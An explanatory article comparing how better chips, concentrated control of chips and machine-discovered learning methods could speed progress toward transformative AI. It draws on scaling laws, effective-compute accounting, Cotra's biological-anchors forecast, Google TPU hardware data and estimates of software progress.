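# Better chips, control of chips, or machine-discovered learning methods: which route leads to transformative AI?

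## What could make AI advance faster than added computing power alone?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from data, and developers have improved them largely by using more computation to train them. Three other developments could speed up progress. Engineers could build chips that do more computation per dollar and per joule. One company or country could gain control of a large share of the world's chips. AI systems could discover better ways to learn than the ones people have given them. The milestone in this debate is transformative AI, which would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Definitions vary slightly, and Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology.

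### Counting computation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, would finish this training in 17 days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

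Inference compute is the computing power a company uses to run a model after training. Many chips can both train and run models, so while a company is using a chip to answer customers' questions, it cannot use that chip to train its next model.

### How error falls as compute grows

A language model trains by repeatedly predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how far off the predictions are. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that the loss falls along a power law as the model, the dataset or the compute grows, provided the other two are not in short supply. Developers can therefore estimate how much a larger run will help before they pay for it, as the textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

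In its compute-only form the law reads

L(C) ≈ E + K · C^(−κ)

where L is the loss, C the training compute and K a constant. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Everything above the floor is reducible error, and the exponent κ sets how fast it shrinks. The same multiplication of compute always buys the same percentage cut, so each further cut costs more FLOP than the one before.

Chien-Ping Lu (2026) uses an exponent of 0.063 in a chart in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*. At that value, doubling the compute cuts the reducible error by about 4 percent, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 14 percent. Halving the reducible error takes about 60,000 times the compute (2^(1/0.063)).

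According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. At that pace, a 60,000-fold increase takes 6.8 years if nothing else improves. If better software also cuts the compute requirement threefold each year, the combined gain is 15x a year and the time falls to 4.1 years. With a tenfold yearly software gain, it falls to 2.8 years.

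Lu's own calculation uses a harsher assumption, that the physical budget stays the same every year. Under the formula, accumulating the same compute would take some 60,000 years with no efficiency gains, but about 20 years if efficiency doubles every 16 months. Lu therefore argues that scaling cannot continue without repeated doublings of efficiency.

These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on the exponent, which Lu sets at 0.063 for the chart without deriving it. The same halving would take about 100 times the compute with an exponent of 0.15, and a million times with 0.05. Researchers have had trouble estimating such parameters. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published an influential set of three fits, known as Chinchilla, after their model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce one of the three and could not. They found that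 the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the printed values. The error bars were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, while Hoffmann's team probably ran fewer than 500. The corrected fit did agree with the team's other two methods.

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams also disagreed about how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Later work traced much of that disagreement to accounting choices, such as which parameters Kaplan's team counted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Hoffmann's advice holds up under a range of perturbations. The general shape of the law is therefore better supported than any particular exponent.

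The scaling law also predicts a model's error, not its capabilities. Halving the reducible error does not double anything a user would notice, and the law does not predict the loss at which a model becomes able to write a working program. It best describes pre-training, the long initial phase of next-token prediction. Lu concedes that researchers have not settled on a formula for the training that follows or for the extra thinking a model does when it answers. Those later stages matter a great deal. The frontier score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature.

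### What effective compute consists of

Software efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability with the methods and data available at the time. Many authors call it algorithmic efficiency, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page counts better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives two examples of such improvements: the arrival of reasoning models, and the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models.

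Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date, so it combines hardware and software progress in one measure. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP using that method counts as 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP. Ho calls this measure oversimplified because it assumes a method saves the same share of compute in small and large runs, when some methods save a larger share as runs grow.

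Training compute depends on how much a developer spends on the run and on price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar of chips buys. Spending, price-performance and software efficiency therefore all drive the growth of effective compute. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs grow 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x. The product is 5.2x, close to the 5x that Epoch AI observes for training compute directly, though the figures cover somewhat different years. Ben Cottier and colleagues found slower cost growth, 2.4x a year since 2016, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which covers an earlier period and a different set of models.

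Software is the least certain of the three. The error bars on the pre-training estimates that Ho collected run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. A standard figure from 2024 is about 3x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x for catch-up progress, which is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability someone has already reached. Ho's best guess is 10x, with an 80 percent range from 2x to 50x.

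Growth in effective compute is the product of growth in spending, chip performance per dollar and software, so each factor's share can be calculated on a logarithmic scale. If software improves 3x a year, spending accounts for about 45 percent of the growth, chip performance per dollar for 15 percent and software for 40 percent. If software improves 10x a year, the shares are 32, 10 and 58 percent. Chip performance per dollar contributes the least in both cases.

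Money buys both more chips and more hours on each chip. In a breakdown of training compute since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run had grown 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x and the length of the run 1.53x. Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. After that, developers who want to keep up the pace will have to use still more chips. A summary on Epoch AI's *Publications* page puts the compute and infrastructure bill of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. That bill covers everything the company does with its chips, so any one training run accounts for only part of it.

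### Where the three routes enter

Better chips raise price-performance. Where electricity is scarcer than money, work per joule plays the same role.

Control of chips raises one actor's share of the world's chips without adding to the total. A company that went from a tenth of the world's chips to four tenths would have four times the compute, about what ten months of growth at 5x a year would bring. It could make that gain only once, and even control of every chip would give it no more than ten times its original compute. Better chips and better software have no such arithmetical ceiling. Unlike those two routes, however, control takes chips away from rivals or denies them new ones.

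Discovered learning methods raise software efficiency. A learning rule is the procedure that changes a model's parameters in response to data or reward. People devised the rules behind today's leading models. In meta-learning, a learning process finds or improves the rule. The baseline for judging this route is the software progress that human researchers would make anyway. Suppose people alone would deliver 3x a year, and machine-discovered methods raise the total to 10x. In the worked example, human progress cuts the time needed to halve the reducible error from 6.8 years to 4.1, and the discovered methods cut it to 2.8, saving a further 1.3 years.

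The routes can be combined, and their gains multiply. A developer that doubles its price-performance, its share of the chips and its software efficiency has eight times the effective compute. The routes also depend on one another, since researchers need chips to test new methods, and a method that saves more in larger runs is most useful to whoever can afford them. They overlap as well. Lu divides efficiency into the silicon, the precision of the arithmetic, the model's architecture and the systems software that keeps the chips busy, and warns that these interact strongly. For instance, low-precision arithmetic gives its full benefit only on chips with circuits for it.

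### The biological-anchors forecast

Forecasters use this split to turn a vague question about dates into two narrower ones about how much compute transformative AI (TAI) would take and when someone could afford it. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra published it as a work in progress while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

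To estimate the requirement, Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. No single reading of that question is obviously right, so she used several, called anchors, and gave each a weight. The figures below come from Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report and assume the methods of 2020.

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
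|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that matches the brain's processing power and gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
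| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after up to about 30 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the chance that every anchor is too low. "Horizon" here means the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty.

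She projected the same three factors to estimate affordability. Spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 percent of the output of the world's largest economy. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold. Software improvements would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100, and she gave 2050 as her median.

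Other forecasts kept the method but changed the inputs. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson guessed that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform a fifth of them. He also modelled AI systems speeding up the research along the way. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model combines a different estimate of the requirement with projections of software progress, investment and the cost of compute.

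*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, reviews Cotra's forecast using John Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, but they expected software to improve about 1.3x a year, and the measured rate was 3x. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and it grew 10.7x. Faster software progress accounts for roughly three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither of them had modelled.

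A rough calculation shows how much such a difference matters. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 300 billion times higher. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5x a year, which would close the gap around 2049. Growth of 3.6x a year would close it in 2041, and 10.7x a year would close it in 2031.

Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on software than on any other part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute required to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system nobody has built. The argument was reasonable, but according to Alexander it failed because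 AlexNet-level image recognition was an easy task with most of the savings already made, whereas the compute required for hard, recent capabilities falls much faster.

The correction deserves some suspicion too. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board). Alexander checks this date against current opinion, which is not independent evidence. The 3x figure for software progress is also one value from a wide range, and if Ho's 10x is nearer the truth, the revised forecast repeats Cotra's error on a smaller scale. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had earlier made a similar objection, arguing that the model produced overconfident forecasts because it treated software progress and the fall in compute prices as single fixed values.

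Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised a deeper objection. He expected a paradigm change that no multiplier could represent. If a new learning method produced an ability that the old methods could not reach with any amount of compute, its gain in software efficiency would have no finite value, and the split would not apply to it. Cotra had allowed for breakthroughs of roughly this kind, in which an impossible training problem becomes feasible. In 2026, Alexander judged that none had yet occurred, and that even reasoning models were too small a change to qualify.

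## How much do better chips contribute?

Better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in training compute. Most of the rest comes from spending on more chips and longer runs. If that spending slowed, better chips would account for a larger share of the growth.

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip built for neural networks, is a useful example because its basic design has hardly changed since the first training version, TPU v2, in 2017. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares five generations, ending with the seventh version, Ironwood. The team works for Google, and the speeds it reports are peak figures that real training does not reach.

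| Version | Year | Peak 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chips per pod | Power per chip (v2 = 1) | 16-bit work per joule (v2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 46 | 700 | 256 | 1 | 1 |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 | 900 | 1,024 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 | 1,200 | 4,096 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 2,765 | 8,960 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood (v7) | 2025 | 2,307 | 7,300 | 9,216 | 3.4 | 14.7 |

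A teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second. A pod is a group of chips that Google wires together as one machine, and power per chip is the pod's rated power divided by its number of chips.

### Splitting a hundredfold gain

An Ironwood chip is 50 times as fast as a TPU v2 chip in the same 16-bit number format. In an 8-bit format that v2 lacked, Ironwood reaches 4,614 teraFLOP/s, 100 times v2's 16-bit speed. Google's headline figure of a 3,600-fold gain compares whole pods, and the Ironwood pod has 36 times as many chips.

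The hundredfold gain per chip is the product of three factors. Using lower-precision numbers doubled the speed, and each chip draws 3.4 times as much power. The remaining factor of 14.7 comes from doing more work per joule at the same precision, which improved by about 40 percent a year over eight years. On a logarithmic scale, work per joule accounts for 58 percent of the gain, power for 27 percent and precision for 15 percent.

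More silicon also made the chips faster. An Ironwood package holds two compute dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), while earlier training TPUs had one. If each die were the same size as before, the second die would explain a doubling of speed, but the total area may have more than doubled. This factor overlaps with the other three, since a larger area of silicon also draws more power.

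Work per joule rose unevenly, by only 6 percent between v4 and v5p and then 2.8-fold between v5p and Ironwood. An observer in 2023 could easily have concluded that progress had stalled.

### What the engineers changed

Smaller transistors let engineers fit more circuits on a die. Until about 2004, each shrink also let them lower the voltage enough to keep power per square millimetre constant, which is called Dennard scaling. Shrinking transistors no longer lowers the voltage enough to do this, so denser chips run hotter, and Google has cooled its training TPUs with liquid since 2018. On-chip memory has also shrunk more slowly than logic. It grew fourfold from 32 megabytes in TPU v2 to 128 in Ironwood, while arithmetic throughput grew fiftyfold.

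Specialised circuits gave the largest early gain. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and a TPU does this in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers and adders in which each cell passes numbers on to its neighbour. The TPU v2's grid is 128 by 128, so the chip can fetch a value once and use it 128 times, and one grid performs 32,768 operations per clock cycle. By contrast, a general-purpose processor spends most of its energy on overhead. A common engineering estimate is that a 16-bit multiplication uses about 1 picojoule, while controlling a single instruction uses 20 to 40 picojoules.

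According to Jouppi and colleagues, the first TPU, which could run models but not train them, did 30 times as much work per joule as the graphics processing units (GPUs) of its day. GPUs are the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. Other companies have since built similar circuits for matrix arithmetic, so designers cannot get that gain again.

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff predicted in 2019 that specialised chips would hit an "accelerator wall", after which most further gains would have to come from better transistors. The Google team claims that TPUs have overcome this limit, but that is hard to reconcile with its own account, in which TPUs evolved mainly by gaining more and larger components within the same design. Denser silicon, better packaging and more power made those additions possible.

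Shorter numbers need smaller arithmetic circuits and take less energy to move. For TPU v2, Google devised a 16-bit format called BF16, which gives 8 bits to the exponent (which sets the number's range) and 7 to the fraction (which sets its precision), because neural networks need range more than precision. Google's eighth-generation TPUs use numbers as short as 4 bits. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists a 4-bit peak of 12,600 teraFLOP/s for the training version, TPU 8t. This is 2.7 times Ironwood's 8-bit peak, but the shorter format accounts for a factor of 2, leaving 1.4 for everything else. The format can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1.

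Memory bandwidth and the links between chips have improved much less than arithmetic speed. TPU v2 could perform 66 operations in the time it needed to fetch one byte from its main memory. Ironwood can perform 316, so its matrix units stand idle unless the program uses each byte several times as often as on v2. Training with large matrices allows a lot of reuse, but answering a single user's question allows much less, which is why memory bandwidth matters so much for inference. Ironwood's links to other chips have only 2.4 times the bandwidth per chip that v2's had, although Gupta and Mugazambi say that TPU 8t doubles Ironwood's figure.

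### How much of the peak speed training achieves

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of 500 AI supercomputers, assumes that training reaches 40 percent of the chips' peak speed. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for one another. From that level, better utilisation could provide a one-time gain of at most 2.5x. Epoch AI found that utilisation had risen about 1.1x a year, but it had figures for only 22 models and considered the evidence weak.

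Failures also take up time. Google calls the share of a run that makes useful progress its goodput, and reported 97 percent for Gemini 1.0, trained on TPU v4, and 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, trained on several v5p pods in different data centres. A larger machine has more parts that can fail, so Google keeps spares. An Ironwood pod can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each with 1,024 chips in reserve, and optical switches swap in the spares when other chips break.

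Google's Ironwood chip is rated at five times the 16-bit speed of v5p, and Google Cloud reports that the speed its fleet achieved in January 2026 had risen in line with that rating. Operating emissions per operation fell about 3.7-fold, more than the 2.8-fold gain in rated efficiency would imply. These are Google's measurements of its own fleet, but they suggest that the rated gains carried over to actual use.

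### Yearly gains per dollar and per joule

Epoch AI estimates from sales data that chip price-performance grew 49 percent a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. For each quarter, it divides the total computing performance of the chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them. It measures performance as a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. Developers who also switch to lower-precision numbers therefore gain more than 49 percent.

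Three years is a short record, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But a longer comparison also gives 49 percent a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, a 37-fold gain in price-performance over nine years. Earlier estimates from Epoch AI were lower, at 39 percent a year for machine-learning GPUs (a doubling every 2.1 years) and 30 percent from its hardware database. The methods differ too much for these figures to show that progress has sped up.

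Price-performance also depends on profit margins. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, largely because Google pays close to manufacturing cost while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. The gap was smaller when SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, tested chips running models, with Google's Ironwood TPU delivering up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. Google claims that TPU 8t offers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar. That equals the ratio of TPU 8t's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic to Ironwood's in 8-bit, so the gain is probably smaller for models that cannot train in 4 bits.

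Estimates of energy efficiency agree more closely:

- Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers the leading GPUs and TPUs, and puts Nvidia's H100 at up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule.
- The TPU series also gives 40 percent a year at constant precision.
- Pilz and colleagues found 34 percent a year for whole supercomputers, including cooling and power conversion.

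### A quarter of the growth in training compute

Spending has grown much faster than either rate. In Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, or 2.7x a year. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period. The computing power sold per quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, and on a logarithmic scale, better performance per dollar accounts for 25 percent of that growth.

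Better chips contribute nearly the same share for training runs. Epoch AI's growth rates for training costs and price-performance imply that better chips account for 24 percent of the growth in training compute. Its breakdown of that growth since 2018, which measures chips by speed instead of price-performance, attributes 27 percent to better chips, 41 percent to using more chips, and 33 percent to longer runs.

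The supercomputer study by Pilz and colleagues is consistent with this once cost is taken into account. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5x a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9x, so performance per dollar grew about 1.3x and accounts for 30 percent of the growth in performance. Better chips would account for half if cost were ignored, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year, but faster chips cost more. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and many of the costs are estimates.

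In the earlier worked example, compute takes 6.8 years to grow 60,000-fold. If price-performance stayed flat while spending grew as before, that growth would take 9.1 years. If each year brought two years' worth of gains in price-performance, it would take 5.5 years.

These shares depend on an investment boom. If spending on training grew only 1.5x a year and chips kept improving at their current rate, total growth in compute would slow to 2.2x a year, and chips would supply half of it.

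### Limits of conventional chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS transistors, which lose energy whenever they switch or send a signal along a wire. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that such processors could reach at most 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what the processors of 2023 achieved. The estimate combines limits calculated from the losses in the wires with limits calculated from the main uses of energy in a processor designed purely for efficiency.

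At 40 percent a year, chips would reach that ceiling around 2039. The estimate is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, so the date could be as early as about 2033 or as late as about 2046. With a fixed supply of electricity, 200 times the compute would cut a model's reducible error by about 28 percent under Lu's illustrative exponent. On the central estimate, conventional chips have well over a decade of improvement left, but their remaining efficiency gains fall far short of the 60,000-fold increase in the worked example.

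The first limit engineers reach may be the energy needed to move data. *AI+HW 2035*, a research roadmap (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), says that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it. One read from ordinary memory outside the chip takes over a thousand times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication. Designers respond by stacking memory chips and placing them close to the processor. The roadmap proposes layering memory and logic in a single block, though this is harder to cool. Its goal is a thousandfold efficiency gain in ten years. If chips keep improving at 40 percent a year, they will become about 29 times as efficient in that time, and better models and software would have to supply a further 35-fold gain.

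Advanced memory is also in short supply. Ironwood has 192 gigabytes of it, 12 times as much as TPU v2. A worldwide shortage of memory chips took hold in late 2025, when Epoch AI's price series ends, so the 49 percent rate does not reflect the shortage's effect on prices since then.

Electricity is the most immediate constraint on the size of AI supercomputers. The power needs of the leading systems doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, when xAI's Colossus drew about 300 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues project that a leading system in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expect power to become the main constraint. But Anson Ho and co-authors, in a December 2025 piece listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, consider power less of a bottleneck than most people think. Construction has kept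 up so far, and the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

More efficient GPUs have a limited effect on an AI data centre's power demand, because GPUs account for only about 40 percent of it. Halving their consumption while everything else stayed the same would cut the site's demand by 20 percent. Networking, other processors and cooling have to improve as well.

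### Analog, optical and brain-inspired chips

Some researchers hope to avoid these limits with analog chips, which store a model's weights (its parameters) as electrical conductances and multiply by passing current through them, so the weights never have to move. Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM tested one in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023). It achieved up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about nine times the H100's figure, though at lower precision. A speech-recognition network ran on these chips almost as accurately as in ordinary software, but it had only 45 million weights and needed five chips. At that density, a model with 100 billion weights would need about 11,000 chips.

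Optical chips multiply with light. In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), a team at the company Lightmatter ran standard image and language networks on an optical processor with accuracy close to that of electronic chips. The processor performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule, a little over half of what an H100 can do. Converting between light and electronic signals uses much of the energy that the optics save. Light is already well established in the links between chips, as in Google's optical switches.

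IBM's NorthPole chip keeps memory next to computation, an idea taken from the brain, but it uses ordinary digital circuits. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Dharmendra Modha and colleagues reported that NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process. NorthPole stores the whole network in on-chip memory, which limits the size of the model, and it cannot train models.

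All three results come from running trained networks that are small by current standards. Training is harder because it changes the weights repeatedly, and small errors can build up. The memory cells in IBM's analog chip are slow to rewrite and wear out, and their values drift. Frontier training also needs thousands of linked chips and mature software. Conventional chips keep improving, and at 40 percent a year they would match a ninefold lead in efficiency in six and a half years, which is not long to turn a laboratory device into a product. Chen and colleagues list analog and optical hardware among the promising directions for the next decade.

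### AI's part in chip design

AI could also speed up the design of conventional chips. Google's best-known attempt, later named AlphaChip, arranges the large blocks on a chip, a task called floorplanning. The system places blocks one at a time and receives a reward for short wires and low congestion. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers.

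Other researchers doubted the result. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a much older search technique, generally did as well or better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the critics had skipped the pre-training on earlier chips, used far less compute and stopped training too soon. Those are serious objections, but Google's strongest evidence comes from its own unpublished chip designs, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute by repeating the test.

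Google says it has used AlphaChip in several TPU generations, with wires a few percent shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Even if this is accurate, the improvement is small compared with a 40 percent yearly gain in efficiency. Later evidence is weaker. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its coding agent, had removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit for a coming TPU, but standard design tools found the same simplification at a later stage. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* calls the chip "designed for AI with AI", but much of the process it describes is collaboration between AI researchers and chip engineers. In 2026, Chen and colleagues, including Mirhoseini, still treat AI-driven design as a goal and call for open datasets and shared benchmarks to measure it.

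Designing chips faster would matter more than shortening their wires. Jouppi and colleagues say that designing, manufacturing and deploying an accelerator takes two to three years. If each generation brought the same improvement but arrived after two years instead of three, a yearly gain of 49 percent would become 82 percent. But AI can shorten only the design part of that cycle, and part of each generation's improvement comes from new manufacturing processes, which become available on a separate schedule. None of the results so far shows that AI has brought a new generation of chips to market sooner.

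## How fast does software reduce the computing power needed?

Chip price-performance rises about 49 percent a year. Nearly every estimate of software progress is higher, but the estimates vary by more than a factor of ten. Anson Ho's range is 2x to 50x a year. In the worked example, where training compute grows 5x a year, halving the reducible error would take 4.8 years if software progress is 2x a year and 2.0 years if it is 50x.

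### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed level

One way to measure software progress is to track how the smallest training compute among models that reach a chosen level of capability falls over time. Researchers often report the result as a halving time. If the compute needed halves every m months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/m) in a year. Halving every 8 months is therefore a reduction of about 2.8x a year, and halving every 16 months is about 1.7x.

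In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports as a 97.7 percent cut.

To measure software progress in recent language models, researchers mostly rely on models that companies have released, and they need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep the compute secret, and popular benchmarks soon become too easy to show differences between strong models. Each trend line is therefore based on only a few models, and a coincidence can produce an absurd result. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed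 similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements kept falling fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho suggests treating such cases as outliers and looking at the median of many trend lines.

Aaron Scher's analysis for MIRI, the source of the 16x to 60x estimate for catch-up progress, uses models from 2023 to 2025. He drew best-fit lines through the models that had reached their level of capability with the least compute at the time. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16x a year. Scher's overall guess is 20x a year, with an 80 percent range of 2x to 200x.

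Comparing two training runs that used similar amounts of compute gives a lower figure. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Ho's review compares that improvement with the gains from extra compute in other GPT models, and estimates that the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

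### Fitting an equation to many models

The alternative is to write an equation that links capability, compute and date, and fit it to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, a collection that researchers have used for decades. Their starting point was the scaling law of Hoffmann's team, which separates the effect of a model's size from the effect of its data:

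L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L and E are again the loss and its floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. To represent better software, the team replaced N and D with effective values that grow over time:

N_eff = N · e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is a model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. A newer model thus performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it does. The fitting program finds the growth rates n and d that best match the recorded losses. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

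The team's preferred version estimated that the computing power needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7x reduction a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. The standard figure of 3x comes from this estimate. The interval was too narrow, and a later calculation with updated data, which Ho reports in his review, widened it to between 1.5x and 64x.

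Estimates depend on the method even when the task stays the same. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had earlier fitted a similar equation to image classifiers and found that the computing power needed halved every 9 months, a 2.5x improvement each year. Hernandez and Brown's method had given 1.7x a year for the same kind of task, which is within the 95 percent interval of Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, about 1.4x to 8x.

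Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow test of a modern model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Models that never took the same test can then appear on the same scale, as long as other models link their tests. The team then related capability to training compute:

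C = k · ln F + b

C is the model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much capability rises with more compute, and b represents the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The estimate of k comes from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Within a generation, Meta trained models of different sizes with the same methods and data, so differences in their capability should mostly reflect compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

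Small changes in k have a large effect because k is in an exponent. A k of 0.20, from Llama 2, gives 4x a year, while a k of 0.12, from Llama 3.1, gives 20x. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so better software must account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but have no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1x to 50x.

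Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker made another estimate in a 2025 study of how slower compute growth would affect the length of the tasks AI can complete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their central figure as 1.27 on a natural-log scale, or about 3.6x a year, while Ho's review lists it as 3x.

The table gives the main estimates for training. Intervals are 95 percent unless otherwise noted, and the widest combine results from several model families or trend lines.

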